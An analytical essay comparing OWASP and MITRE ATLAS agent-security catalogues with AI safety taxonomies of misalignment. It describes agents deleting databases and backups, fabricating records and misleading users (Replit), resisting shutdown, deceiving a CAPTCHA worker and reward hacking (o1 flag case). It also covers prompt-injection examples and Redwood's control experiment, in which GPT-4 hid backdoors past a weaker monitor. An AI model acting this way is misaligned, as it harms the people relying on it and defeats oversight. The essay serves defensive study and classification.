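In 2025 OWASP began to catalogue what can go wrong when a model has a task and tools to carry it out. The LLM list already covered excessive agency, but Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, who led the new list for agents, write in its launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, that they felt they had to go deeper. Their group's first document, a February 2025 taxonomy of threats to agents, brought misalignment back into an OWASP catalogue about a year and a half after the LLM working group had dropped it.

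### The seventh threat

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), version 1.1 of that taxonomy, lists 17 threats, including T7, "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors". *Agent Security*, from securedgenai, uses the same number and name in a list of 15 threats that probably reflects the original version.

OWASP describes T7 in two different ways. In the summary table, the threat arises when agents develop misaligned strategies "without direct malicious input". OWASP attributes this behaviour to advanced reasoning and distinguishes it from random error and from hallucination (false but plausible output). In the longer description, T7 occurs when attackers exploit prompt injection or a model's own tendency to bypass constraints to reach a goal.

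The examples fit the summary table better. None of the five mentions an attacker:

- A stock-trading system with a profit target makes unauthorised trades or orders restricted materials.
- An agent changes its own availability targets so that nobody can shut it down.
- An agent hires a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep machines out, and claims to have a vision impairment.
- A military drone in a simulation treats its operator's order to abort as an obstacle to the mission.
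- An agent trades shares on inside information about a merger.

Some of these examples are weaker evidence than others. OWASP introduces the drone story with "reportedly", and the US Air Force colonel who told it in 2023 later said it was a thought experiment and that nobody had actually run it.

The table compares T7 with three related threats. Only T5 is similarly unclear about whether there has to be an attacker.

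| Threat | What happens | Does OWASP's text require an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| T5, Cascading Hallucination Attacks | An agent stores or passes on false information, which then grows | Not in the general explanation, but all four examples have one |
| T6, Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation | Someone redirects the agent's plans | Yes |
| T7, Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors | The agent takes harmful or forbidden steps towards its goal | No in the summary, yes in the longer description |
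| T13, Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems | A malicious or compromised agent works among the others | Yes |

OWASP's method may have contributed to the confusion. The document defines threat modelling as analysing a system "from an adversarial perspective", but one of the four questions it recommends is "What can go wrong?", which covers accidents as well as attacks. Careless editing is at least as likely an explanation. One passage says the taxonomy adds no supply-chain threat because the LLM list already has one, but the table then lists supply-chain compromise as T17.

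OWASP's first recommendation against T7 is to train models to recognise and refuse harmful tasks. Like the advice in the 2023 alignment entry, this is of little use to companies that rent their model. They can follow the other recommendations, which include requiring human confirmation for risky actions, keeping logs, and checking whether the agent's output is consistent with its reasoning. OWASP adds that the threat is "at an early stage" and that Anthropic and OpenAI have published some work on it.

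### Ten risks for agents

OWASP released the Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The descriptions and examples below come from *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), the slides for a January NIST talk by John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's text changes what the agent is trying to do | Hidden text in an email turns a request for a summary into an order to send out the whole thread |
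| ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | A crafted request to clean out old items makes it delete valid records |
| ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acquires more authority than it should have | A powerful access token leaks to a lesser agent, which an attacker then uses to expose private code |
| ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside tool, prompt or agent turns out to be poisoned or fake | A tool's output suggests further steps, and the agent takes them |
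| ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | A web page tells the agent Auto-GPT to download and run a script |
| ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in memory steers later behaviour | Planted text makes Google's Gemini give wrong answers weeks later |
| ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages | An attacker registers a fake agent with a copied description |
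| ASI08, Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through linked agents | A security agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and others shut down the network |
| ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People trust the agent's output too much | An assistant calls a fraudulent payment safe, and a finance worker approves it |
| ASI10, Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts as an insider threat | A coding agent deletes a production database |

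Only the eighth and tenth examples could happen without an attacker. The false alarm in the eighth might come from a hallucination or a planted alert.

OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors and a review board with representatives from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, a British AI research institute. Sotiropoulos and his co-leads name eleven reviewers: Apostol Vassilev of NIST, Vasilios Mavroudis and Josh Collier of the Turing Institute, Hyrum Anderson of Cisco, Peter Bryan and Dan Jones of Microsoft's AI red team, Egor Pushkin of Oracle, Matt Saner of Amazon Web Services, Michael Bargury of Zenity, the security author Chris Hughes, and Alejandro Saucedo of the Institute for Ethical AI. The launch post describes the board's members as leading voices in AI security, and none of the jobs it lists is in alignment research.

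### What makes an agent rogue

*Rogue agents*, a lesson from the security vendor Snyk, defines rogue agents as "malicious or compromised AI agents" that depart from their intended function or authorised scope. Each action may look reasonable by itself, so a control that checks actions one at a time may let them all through.

Rogue Agents and Agent Goal Hijack can both describe an agent that is doing the wrong thing. Snyk separates them by stage, treating a hijack as one of the intrusions that can start the problem and Rogue Agents as the loss of control once the agent's behaviour has begun to drift. Indusface, another security vendor, separates them by cause. It describes a hijack as an attacker actively redirecting the agent, either live or through planted text, and interprets Rogue Agents as misalignment with no attacker involved.

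An example in PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, in which an agent keeps sending out data after somebody has removed the poisoned source, suggests a practical test for telling a rogue agent from a hijacked one. If the office assistant obeys the hidden text in the invoice and forwards the customer list, the company can delete the invoice and see whether the problem ends. The assistant was hijacked if it does, and is rogue if it sends an updated list the following week. In that second case, though, the instruction will often have survived in the assistant's memory, and then Memory and Context Poisoning fits just as well. The test also can't be applied to the assistant that deletes complaints to reduce their number, because there is no poisoned source to remove.

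Descriptions of the entry differ on whether such an assistant belongs in it. Aikido, also a vendor, refers to "compromised or misaligned agents". Sotiropoulos's slides are inconsistent, with one referring to "compromised or malicious agents" and another to an agent that becomes "misaligned or compromised". The launch post illustrates the entry with agents that began to show "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", and doesn't mention compromise there.

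PointGuard AI and Aikido both give the standard example of an agent that is told to cut costs and deletes a company's backups. Nobody has to compromise the agent for this to happen. Suppose the company pays $10,000 a month for storage, of which $3,000 is for backups, and clearing out unused files would save $500. If there is a 1% chance each month of a failure that would cost $1 million without backups, the backups save an expected $10,000 a month, far more than they cost. But the agent is scored only on how much it cuts the storage bill, so deleting the backups scores six times as well as clearing out unused files. This is reward hacking, which the Microsoft and Harvard team listed among the unintended failures in 2019 and PointGuard AI names as one of the entry's common patterns.

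The definition probably came from the earlier taxonomy, where T13 covers malicious and compromised agents and T7 covers misaligned ones. The Top 10 combines both in one entry, with a name close to T13's. "Malicious" could instead describe how the agent behaves, whatever the cause, but this is less likely because an agent that follows a badly chosen target is hardly malicious in that sense either.

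In 2024, Trend Micro had divided rogue AI by cause into malicious systems, which an attacker installs, subverted ones, which an attacker takes over, and accidental ones, which result from human error or the limits of the technology. The agent that deletes backups is accidental. Trend Micro also observed that accidental risk often comes from a weakness that is neither an ATLAS technique nor an OWASP vulnerability. The distinction matters because an investigator who takes "malicious or compromised" literally will look for an intruder and may close the case after finding none.

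In Snyk's main example, a fictional agent called Indexer maintains a company's search index. It reads a poisoned memo, written like ordinary product guidance, that recommends judging documents by how much people use them. Few people open security advisories, so Indexer begins to rank them low, and a compliance review misses a known vulnerability. Investigators find no malicious code and no breach of policy. The memo was an attack, but a well-meaning manager could have written the same words and caused the same harm.

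Snyk compares rogue agents to a real incident that involved no attacker. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes because a faulty software update had left old code running on one server. That program could not reinterpret its task, so the comparison stretches "rogue" to cover an ordinary software error.

OWASP has since taken a clearer position, arguing in its 2026 report on the state of agentic security that AI safety and AI security can't remain separate disciplines once systems have autonomy and tools, according to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases AI Security Report to Empower Security Professionals with New Tools*.

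### The Replit database

Replit's coding agent writes and runs software at a user's request. Oso's *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a vendor's register of incidents, records that in July 2025 the agent ignored an instruction not to change any code 11 times, made up test data and deleted a live production database. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part II* reports that the agent replaced the database with thousands of fake records. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* adds that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, and that the agent misled its user about whether the data could be recovered. Replit's chief executive apologised publicly, and the company introduced backups with a one-click restore. All three accounts are second-hand, from companies that sell security products.

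The OWASP Top 10 uses the incident as the example of a rogue agent, but version 1.1 of OWASP's taxonomy, released at the same time to match the Top 10, lists it under Supply Chain Attacks. The taxonomy's description mentions no tampering by or through a supplier. In that description, the agent hallucinates a database, erases the real one and covers up the failure with invented test results. OWASP blames poor separation between test and production systems, tools that ran without a sandbox, and unvalidated prompts. In Sotiropoulos's talk, the agent instead hallucinates a maintenance task and deletes the database while carrying it out.

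Excessive permissions are the best-supported explanation. The agent could delete production data without anyone's approval, and the same behaviour would have done little damage on a copy. Replit's restore feature also limits the damage without changing what the agent tries to do. But permissions explain only why the deletion was possible, not why the agent attempted it after its user had told it to leave the code alone.

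An error could explain the attempt, since the agent may have lost track of which database was real and thought it was deleting something worthless. Misalignment could also explain it. The incident qualifies as misalignment in the broad sense of unintended behaviour without an attacker, but so would most serious mistakes by an agent. T7 has a stricter definition, which excludes hallucination and random error. Under that definition, OWASP's own account of a hallucinated database counts against calling the deletion misaligned.

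The best evidence of something worse than error is that the agent afterwards produced fake records and gave a misleading answer about recovery, which looks like concealment. But a model that has learned to imitate finished work might also fill an empty table with invented records when it has nothing to hide.

An experiment could help distinguish concealment from gap-filling. Researchers would repeatedly give the agent an empty database that should contain records. The log would show that the agent had deleted the data in half the runs and that a disk had failed in the other half. If the agent invented records equally often in both, it would probably be filling gaps. If it did so much more often when it was to blame, concealment would be the better explanation. The Replit case is a single incident with no such comparison, so it is weak evidence of deception, though it is good evidence that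 an agent's report of its own work can be badly wrong.

Sotiropoulos links such behaviour to optimisation on a slide that has "deceptive" in quotation marks and the comment "not a Terminator Movie". Sotiropoulos also cites an OpenAI paper on hallucinations there, and summarises it as showing that emphasising answers makes hallucinations worse. On this reading, a model that was rewarded more for answering than for admitting failure will tend to report success whether or not it succeeded.

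That would account for the fake records without any intention to deceive, but it fits less well with the talk's Replit slide, where the agent hides the deletion and lies about it. Even under this explanation, the agent is misaligned in the broad sense, because nobody wanted it to habitually report success after a failure. If training produced that habit, better permissions will not remove it.

### Microsoft's two distinctions

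Sotiropoulos and colleagues point out that Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents refers to OWASP's threat document. The taxonomy separates security failures, which damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system, from safety failures, which harm its users or society. It also distinguishes failures that are new with agents, such as those in messages between agents, from existing ones that agents make more serious, such as hallucination.

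Sorting failures by the kind of harm has an advantage over OWASP's definition of a rogue agent, because it doesn't require finding an attacker first. Deleting the backups makes data unavailable, whoever or whatever caused it. The drawback is that one incident can involve both safety and security. If OWASP's account is right, the Replit incident began with a hallucination, a familiar safety problem, and ended with the loss of a database, a security failure.

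The distinction between new and existing failures helps with planning tests. A company that already checks its chatbot for hallucinations can adapt those checks to an agent by also testing what the agent does with the false information, but it will have no existing tests for failures in the messages between agents. Neither distinction sorts failures by cause, so an agent that misunderstood its task could be classified the same way as one that understood it but pursued something else.

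### Treating the agent as an insider

Sotiropoulos advises companies to treat anomalies in an agent's behaviour "like insider threats". An insider threat comes from someone with legitimate access, such as an employee who copies the customer list before joining a competitor. Employers can rarely know who is planning this, so they limit what each person can access, keep records of what people do, and withdraw access quickly when something looks wrong. These measures also suit an agent because, like OWASP's limits on excessive agency, they work whatever causes the behaviour.

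| Measure | What it means for the office assistant | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | It can move complaints to a folder but cannot erase them | It may hide unresolved complaints in the folder |
| Logging | A record links each action to the request behind it | Somebody has to read the record |
| Monitoring | An alert goes off if open complaints fall while replies do not rise | It may send empty replies as well |
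| Revocation | One command cancels its access to mail and files | Any work that depends on the assistant stops |

The problem in the last row is bigger than it looks. Snyk notes that other agents and employees come to rely on an agent's output over time, which makes removing it more disruptive even though its permissions haven't changed. Snyk recommends recording who depends on each agent. It also recommends saving the agent's memory and recent actions before shutting it down, since investigators will otherwise have trouble telling drift from compromise.

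Snyk's main defence against drift is a machine-readable statement of the agent's purpose, which other software enforces. Indexer's statement would list the repositories it may read, and the software would block it from following links elsewhere, even if its password gave it access. Snyk admits that this is an emerging practice and that most teams have never written such a statement for any system. The statement would also do little about Indexer's rankings, because the software would see ranking a security advisory low and ranking an outdated menu low as the same permitted action. Snyk suggests regular checks that important documents can still be found.

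Snyk also proposes a second agent that watches the first. The watcher can drift too, so Snyk would give it a narrow job and no power except to raise an alarm. If both agents use the same model, they may also miss the same problems.

Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and other agencies covers "risks arising from agentic AI behaviour" as well as attacks on agents. It recommends stricter containment than OWASP does, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Following this advice would have kept an agent away from Replit's production database, but it also rules out much of the work companies buy agents to do. Many companies already give agents access to important systems. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, 28 of the 53 agent projects OWASP tracks are coding agents.

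The comparison with employees fails when the model itself causes the misbehaviour. A company that dismisses a dishonest employee hires a different person. If it revokes an agent's access and starts another with the same model and instructions, the new agent will probably behave the same way, as will agents at other companies that use the model for similar work. Revoking access stops that one agent, but somebody still has to find out why training produced the behaviour. That could require comparing versions of the model from different stages of training, and a company that rents the model usually has only the finished version.

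The insider model is also of little help in finding the behaviour before release, because it starts with the insider already at work. Sotiropoulos recommends regular red teaming for rogue behaviour, but a suitable test for the office assistant would have no attacker. The company would copy a mailbox, ask the assistant to reduce the number of open complaints, and count how often it deleted complaints.

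Even if the assistant deleted nothing in 100 independent trials, considerable doubt would remain. An assistant with a true deletion rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of that result, since 0.97^100 is roughly 0.05, yet it would cause about 30 incidents in every 1,000 such requests. The model's developer can run many more trials than most customers, and can change the training if the assistant fails.

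## Comparing the catalogues with taxonomies of misalignment

AI safety researchers routinely test what a model does when nobody attacks it, and they have their own lists of what can go wrong. Most of these lists start from the system's behaviour, and either include an attacker as one possible cause among several or don't mention one.

### The safety taxonomies

The oldest list still in regular use is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, the source of the robot and the vase. It covers accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and traces them to three sources. First, the designers may have written down the wrong objective, which leads to side effects and reward hacking. Second, they may have the right objective but be unable to check it often enough. Nobody can inspect every room after a cleaning robot, so the robot learns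 mostly from signals that are easier to collect, such as whether its camera still shows dirt. Third, the objective may be fine but the learning may cause trouble. The robot might try out a wet mop on an electrical socket, or move to a building where what it learned no longer holds. The paper mentions security only as a neighbouring subject, while the Threat Matrix, published four years later, covers attacks and leaves out accidents.

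*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, divides the risks from very capable AI into four kinds. In misuse, a user gets the system to do harm that its developer did not want. In misalignment, the system does something harmful that it knows its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system does harm without knowing it, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise when many people, companies and systems interact and no single one is at fault.

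Under this division, the office assistant that deletes complaints to reduce their number is misaligned only if it knew that its owner wanted the complaints dealt with. If it simply took the instruction literally, it made a mistake. This definition of "misaligned" is narrower than the usual one and harder to apply, because logs record the assistant's actions but not its knowledge. An investigator could get some evidence by asking the same model, in a fresh session, whether an owner who wants fewer open complaints would be happy to have them deleted. If the model answers no, the assistant probably didn't delete the complaints out of ignorance.

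The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability, so these categories do not depend on whether an AI system knows it is causing harm.

The largest collection is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a database of risks drawn from other people's taxonomies. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks. The first version, from August 2024, had about 770 risks from 43, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). Many frameworks list the same danger, so the total is a better measure of how much people have written about AI risk than of how many separate risks there are.

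The repository sorts each risk in two ways. One is by subject, in seven domains and 24 subdomains. Attacks on AI systems have a subdomain under privacy and security, and AI that pursues its own goals has another under system safety. The other is by cause, with three codes that the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines:

- **Entity:** whether a human or an AI system caused the harm.
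- **Intent:** whether the harm was an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing:** whether it arose before or after deployment.

Each code also has a value for unclear cases, which the office assistant's case requires because the definition does not specify whose goal counts. Deleting complaints was an expected outcome of the assistant pursuing its target, but an unexpected outcome of its owner trying to make customers happier.

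The table applies three of the taxonomies to the two running examples.

| Taxonomy | A stranger hides instructions in an invoice | The assistant deletes complaints to reduce their number |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete Problems in AI Safety | Outside its scope | Reward hacking |
| Google DeepMind | Closest to misuse, though the wrongdoer is not the user | Misalignment or a mistake, depending on what the assistant knew |
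| MIT AI Risk Repository | An attack on an AI system; human, intentional, after deployment | AI pursuing its own goals; AI, intent unclear, after deployment |

All three taxonomies cover the assistant case, but the invoice case fits awkwardly into two of them. In the attack catalogues, the assistant case is the awkward one.

### A crosswalk of seven failures

A crosswalk is a table that matches entries in one catalogue with entries in another. The one below lists seven failures and the nearest entries to each in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), OWASP's 2026 list for language models and OWASP's list for agents. A close match describes the same failure with the same cause. A partial match covers only some cases, or covers the harm without the cause. A nominal match shares a word or a subject but describes something else.

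| Failure | Definition | ATLAS | OWASP LLM list | OWASP agentic list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The system scores well on its target in a way its designers did not want | None | Excessive Agency (partial) | Rogue Agents (partial) |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The system learns a goal that fitted its training but not the new situation | None | Excessive Agency (partial) | Rogue Agents (partial) |
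| Deceptive behaviour | The system misleads people about its actions or aims in order to get something done | LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation (nominal) | Misinformation (nominal) | Rogue Agents (partial) |
| Data poisoning | Somebody corrupts training data to change the model | Training Data Poisoning (close) | Data and Model Poisoning (close) | Memory and Context Poisoning (partial) |
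| Prompt injection | Text makes the model act against its developer's intent | LLM Prompt Injection (close) | Prompt Injection (close) | Agent Goal Hijack (close) |
| Model theft | Somebody copies or steals the model | Extract AI Model (close) | Unbounded Consumption (partial) | None |
| Loss of control | People can no longer correct the system or shut it down | Deploy AI Agent (nominal) | Excessive Agency (partial) | Rogue Agents (partial) |

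Six of the nine matches for the three attacks are close, compared with none of the twelve for the four failures that need no attacker. Seven of those twelve are partial, and all seven come from two entries, Excessive Agency and Rogue Agents.

Neither entry is a clear match. Excessive Agency describes a weakness in the product around the model, and a stricter grader could say that all three of its matches are in name only, although its remedy also limits the harm from a bad objective. Rogue Agents covers misaligned agents under only some of OWASP's descriptions of the entry. "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors", from OWASP's longer taxonomy, would be a better match, but it is not a separate entry in the Top 10.

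A crosswalk built by matching words can be misleading. In ATLAS, for example, "loss of control" refers to an intruder losing control. The ATLAS technique closest to deceptive behaviour comes from the Copilot exercise, in which an attacker's prompt added a citation to a false answer. The reader may see the same false answer whether an attacker or the model's own training produced it, and could detect it in either case by opening the cited document. But removing the attacker's prompt fixes the problem only if the attacker caused it.

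ATLAS comes closest to addressing the four failures without an attacker in its mitigation on alignment. There, MITRE recommends testing models continually for alignment and retraining those that fail. It also warns that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) can remove alignment a model has already learned. A company that follows this mitigation will therefore look for some failures that ATLAS's techniques leave out, though ATLAS does not list which failures to look for.

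### Four differences behind the gaps

The catalogues and the taxonomies differ most obviously in the source of the harm. Trend Micro recounts a case that OpenAI published in 2024, from a test of its model o1 on a hacking exercise. The task was to get hidden text, the "flag", from a target program, but the target was broken and would not start. The model found a control interface that the testers had left accessible, used it to list the programs on the host computer, and tried to find out why the target had failed. When it could not repair the target, it started a new copy with a command that printed the flag, and read the flag in the log.

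OpenAI called this reward hacking. If an intruder had taken the same steps, an analyst could have recorded them under the ATLAS tactics Discovery and Execution, and the log would have looked much the same. But the testers had asked the model to break into one program, and it got the answer from somewhere else; it was not attacking them. ATLAS has terms for each action but no term for the incident as a whole.

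The catalogues also cover whole systems, while the taxonomies cover the models inside them. Suppose a company uses one model in two products, a search assistant that can only read mail and an office assistant that can also delete it. OWASP's advice on agency treats the two very differently, because only the office assistant can destroy anything. An alignment researcher would expect both to have the same tendency to satisfy a target by the easiest route, because that tendency comes from the model they share. Fixing the permissions in one product doesn't protect the next product built on the model, and testing the model alone can't show how much damage it could do in a particular product.

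This line is less clear than it looks. In its entry on access through a model's API, MITRE notes that products relying on the same model share its vulnerabilities. Conversely, in its mitigation on alignment, MITRE treats an agent's alignment as depending partly on the agent's purpose, tools and privileges. Both points matter more for agents than for chatbots, because customers connect a few models to many tools.

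The third difference is timing. An attack on a deployed product begins when somebody sends the email or uploads the file, whereas goal misgeneralisation begins in training and may stay hidden long afterwards. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for getting a coin, which always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran skilfully past it to the end. Unlike in reward hacking, the reward was correct, but getting the coin and reaching the end had always coincided in training, and the agent had learned the wrong goal.

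The attack catalogues cover training only where somebody tampers with it. MITRE's technique Training Data Poisoning includes the manipulation of feedback, and according to its description, the resulting behaviour can persist after the poisoned data is gone. If a competitor hires people to give high ratings to confident wrong answers, and a developer trains a chatbot on those ratings, that counts as poisoning. If honest raters give the same ratings because they can't spot the errors, the data and the overconfident chatbot are the same, but no technique applies. Checking a sample of ratings against expert answers would reveal the problem in both cases, so the two fields could use the same test here.

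The last difference is in the evidence an entry needs. Even MITRE's lowest maturity rating, "feasible", requires that a technique has worked in research. The MIT AI Risk Repository takes risks from any framework its editors include, and the evidence behind those frameworks varies widely. Its December 2025 additions include a framework that sorts 499 publicly reported incidents, a MITRE report on 135 incidents involving chatbots, and a paper that models how catastrophes might unfold, with sudden and gradual loss of control as two of its six cases.

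Requiring a recorded case works well when people can recover from the first case. Defenders learned about SQL injection from break-ins, and the companies involved mostly recovered. If a failure could not be reversed, a catalogue of documented cases would come too late to help. But arguments about future systems are easy to produce and hard to refute, and testers would not know where to start with a list that included all of them.

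There is also evidence that goes beyond argument but falls short of a recorded disaster. When Apollo Research examined o1 for OpenAI, it judged that an early version had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming, meaning pursuing hidden aims while misleading the people in charge. Apollo also judged that the model could not scheme in ways that would lead to catastrophe, but called this a subjective belief and said that its tests could not definitively rule out such scheming. More evidence has appeared since then. In 2026, models from several developers broke into real companies' systems during security tests.

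The safety taxonomies would benefit from a field like MITRE's maturity rating. Neither of the MIT repository's two ways of sorting risks shows how strong the evidence is, so a reader cannot tell which failures have happened and which have only been imagined. Adding the field would take little work and would not imply that only attacks matter.

### The case for separate lists

One argument for keeping the lists apart is that an attack has a legal meaning. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025), a combined framework published by the networking and security company in December 2025, connects the hijacking of an AI system's goals with the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Countries that ratify the convention must criminalise illegal access and interference with data or systems. A stranger who makes an agent delete a company's backups may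 well have committed such a crime. If the agent deletes them because its owner told it to cut costs, there is probably no offender, and a report that files both incidents under one heading could lead the police to look for one.

Separate lists also keep entries precise. A technique in ATLAS is useful because a defender can repeat its steps. Nobody can write goal misgeneralisation as a similar list of steps, because the failure depends on what a model happened to learn. Combining the lists could fill a security catalogue with entries that its users can't act on.

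A failure can be missing from every list, and this has already happened. Trend Micro's 2024 articles on "rogue AI" used the term for any system that acts against the interests of its creators, its users or humanity. One of them, *Rogue AI*, checked how well ATLAS, OWASP's list and the MIT repository covered the subject. The table compares its findings with the current coverage.

| Kind of rogue AI | What happens | Trend Micro's finding in 2024 | Position in 2026 |
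|---|---|---|---|
| Subverted | An attacker takes over an existing system | ATLAS covers the means, such as prompt injection and model poisoning | Both organisations cover it in more detail |
| Malicious | An attacker installs an AI system on somebody else's computers | Missing from ATLAS, and no known case | ATLAS has had Deploy AI Agent since January and rates it realized |
| Accidental | Human error or the limits of the technology cause harm | Often neither an ATLAS technique nor an OWASP vulnerability | Still missing from ATLAS; in OWASP's Rogue Agents on some readings |

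MITRE closed the gap that involved an attacker in about a year and a half. The gap that involved no attacker remains, even though accidents with AI agents have become easier to find. This suggests that it remains more because of what the editors look for than because cases are scarce.

Trend Micro's category of accidental rogues is too broad to support a stronger conclusion. It includes hallucinations, systems with more privileges than anyone intended, and failures of testing. OWASP's 2023 list, then current, covered excess privileges under Excessive Agency and unchecked hallucinations under Overreliance. Systems with correct permissions but a bad objective were the part of the category that neither organisation covered.

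Trend Micro also found that none of the ten OWASP entries was for misalignment itself, though nine were connected to it. Five, including prompt injection and poisoning, could cause misalignment. Overreliance could make its effects worse, and three, including the disclosure of private data, could result from it. This view of misalignment as a state with causes and resulting harms is useful, but it depends on Trend Micro's definition, which counts a compromised system as misaligned. Of the five causes, prompt injection and poisoning usually involve an attacker, and the list does not include bad objectives or badly chosen rewards.

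A compromise is to keep the lists separate and maintain a crosswalk, a table that matches entries across them. This would help an investigator who has ruled out an attacker and needs to know where to look next. The table would need constant work, because MITRE publishes new data monthly and OWASP's identifiers change meaning between editions. Maintenance would not fill the gaps for reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation, because ATLAS has no entries for them.

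### Joining the lists

Cisco's framework is the most direct attempt so far to put security and safety in one catalogue. Chang and colleagues define AI safety as helping to ensure that systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and "in alignment with human values". They argue that attackers exploit both domains at once, for example by using a prompt injection to get past a content filter and steal training data.

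Cisco's framework has four levels. The first has 19 objectives, such as Goal Hijacking and Supply Chain Compromise, the second has 40 techniques, and the third has 112 subtechniques. The fourth, procedures, would record the exact tools and code, but Cisco leaves it out because procedures change too fast to list. Separate taxonomies cover 14 threats to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, and 22 threats to the supply chain.

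Chang and colleagues write that ATLAS has gaps in its coverage of harmful content, attacks that use images or sound, and multi-agent systems. They also object that it relies on documented attacks instead of "forward-looking scenarios", and that it does not prescribe controls or governance. In a comparison across seven dimensions, they give ATLAS one clear yes, for AI security, and Cisco's own framework seven.

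Some of Cisco's criticism is fair: ATLAS covers little about harmful content, and its dependence on past attacks is a weakness. The rest is too harsh. Cisco's table has a "No" for ATLAS on multi-agent systems and tools, but MITRE had added techniques for agents in September 2025, three months before Cisco's report. ATLAS also had 26 mitigations by then. These are recommendations and not a system of governance, but a reader of Cisco's report might think that ATLAS offered no defences.

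It isn't clear that Cisco's framework is much more forward-looking either. Cisco describes the framework's 19 objectives as covering the malicious goals "observed across the AI threat landscape", and plans to update it when theoretical threats materialise. This approach is close to MITRE's.

A bigger obstacle to covering misalignment is that Cisco's framework defines every objective as something an attacker wants, so it has no category for a failure without an attacker. It has no entry for reward hacking or goal misgeneralisation. The entries with similar names describe attacks. Goal Manipulation is a technique for hijacking a system, Reinforcement Signal Corruption is a form of data poisoning, and Rogue Agent Introduction is a way of compromising communication between agents. In a discussion of the Budapest Convention, Cisco's report describes an attacker who "coerces misalignment of a model",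 the same usage as in NIST's 2025 taxonomy.

The framework's safety additions are 25 categories of harmful content, including hate speech, malware, profanity and unauthorised medical advice. They make up more than a fifth of the 112 subtechniques. The report acknowledges that a model can produce such content without an attack, but its catalogue lists all 25 categories, including hallucinations, under an attacker's objective. It therefore classifies a chatbot's invented dosage as part of an attack even when a patient asked in good faith.

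These categories are useful to a company that runs a public chatbot, but they classify a model's outputs, and an agent's misalignment is often visible only in its actions. For example, an assistant that deletes 300 complaints and writes a polite summary has produced no harmful content. Cisco planned to publish a further taxonomy, for agents, which would be the natural place for such a case unless it also started from attackers' goals.

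Cisco's experience is good evidence that putting two lists in one document does not integrate them. The structure of the entries determines what fits, and in this case the structure came from ATT&CK. Cisco's experience is weaker evidence against integrating the lists in general, because a different structure might work.

Trend Micro praised the MIT repository for recording who caused a risk, when, and whether on purpose, and argued that security work needed to combine this with the context of an attack. A catalogue could do so by defining each entry by what the system did and recording the cause in a separate field. "Agent destroys data it was meant to keep" would be one entry, and its cause could be an outsider, a bad objective, an error or unknown. The catalogue would list defences that work whatever the cause under the entry, and other defences under the particular cause they address.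 An investigator could file the incident on the first day with the cause marked unknown and fill it in later.

One drawback is that ATLAS gets much of its value from describing how attackers reach their aims, and an entry defined by its outcome doesn't describe how they do so. MITRE would probably need to keep its present matrix for attacks and add a shorter list of outcomes that both kinds of cause can produce. The cause field would also have the same difficulty with intent as the MIT repository, so its editors would have to state whose goal they mean.

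### The model as one more adversary

Some safety researchers prefer to keep the existing security vocabulary and treat the model as the attacker. Shah and colleagues propose that developers first try to train an aligned model and then, as a second line of defence, treat it as an untrusted insider anyway, much as Sotiropoulos advises companies to treat their agents.

The field of AI control develops the idea through experiments. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research tested ways to get useful work from a model that might be trying to sabotage it. One team told GPT-4 to solve programming problems and hide backdoors, flaws triggered by a rare input, in its solutions. Another team tried to catch the backdoors using GPT-3.5, a weaker model they trusted, and a small number of human checks. In one arrangement, GPT-3.5 rated how suspicious each program was, and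 people examined the most suspicious ones.

Suppose one of 1,000 programs has a backdoor and people can check only 20 of them. If they choose at random, they have a 2% chance of finding it, assuming they recognise a backdoor when they see one. If the weaker model puts the bad program among its 20 most suspicious 60% of the time, checking those 20 raises their chance to 60%. This gain does not depend on knowing why the program has a backdoor. As in ordinary red teaming, the team playing the attacker can keep trying to lower that 60%, but here the intruder is the model.

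The ATLAS tactics would need some adaptation to describe a misaligned model. Initial Access would not apply to a model inside a company, because its owner has already given it access. Defense Evasion, Persistence and Exfiltration would still apply. A model that copied its own files to an outside server would fit MITRE's description of stolen AI artifacts quite well, except that the model would be both the attacker and the stolen artifact. Trend Micro observed in 2024 that a subverted agent could carry out any of the tactics in ATT&CK.

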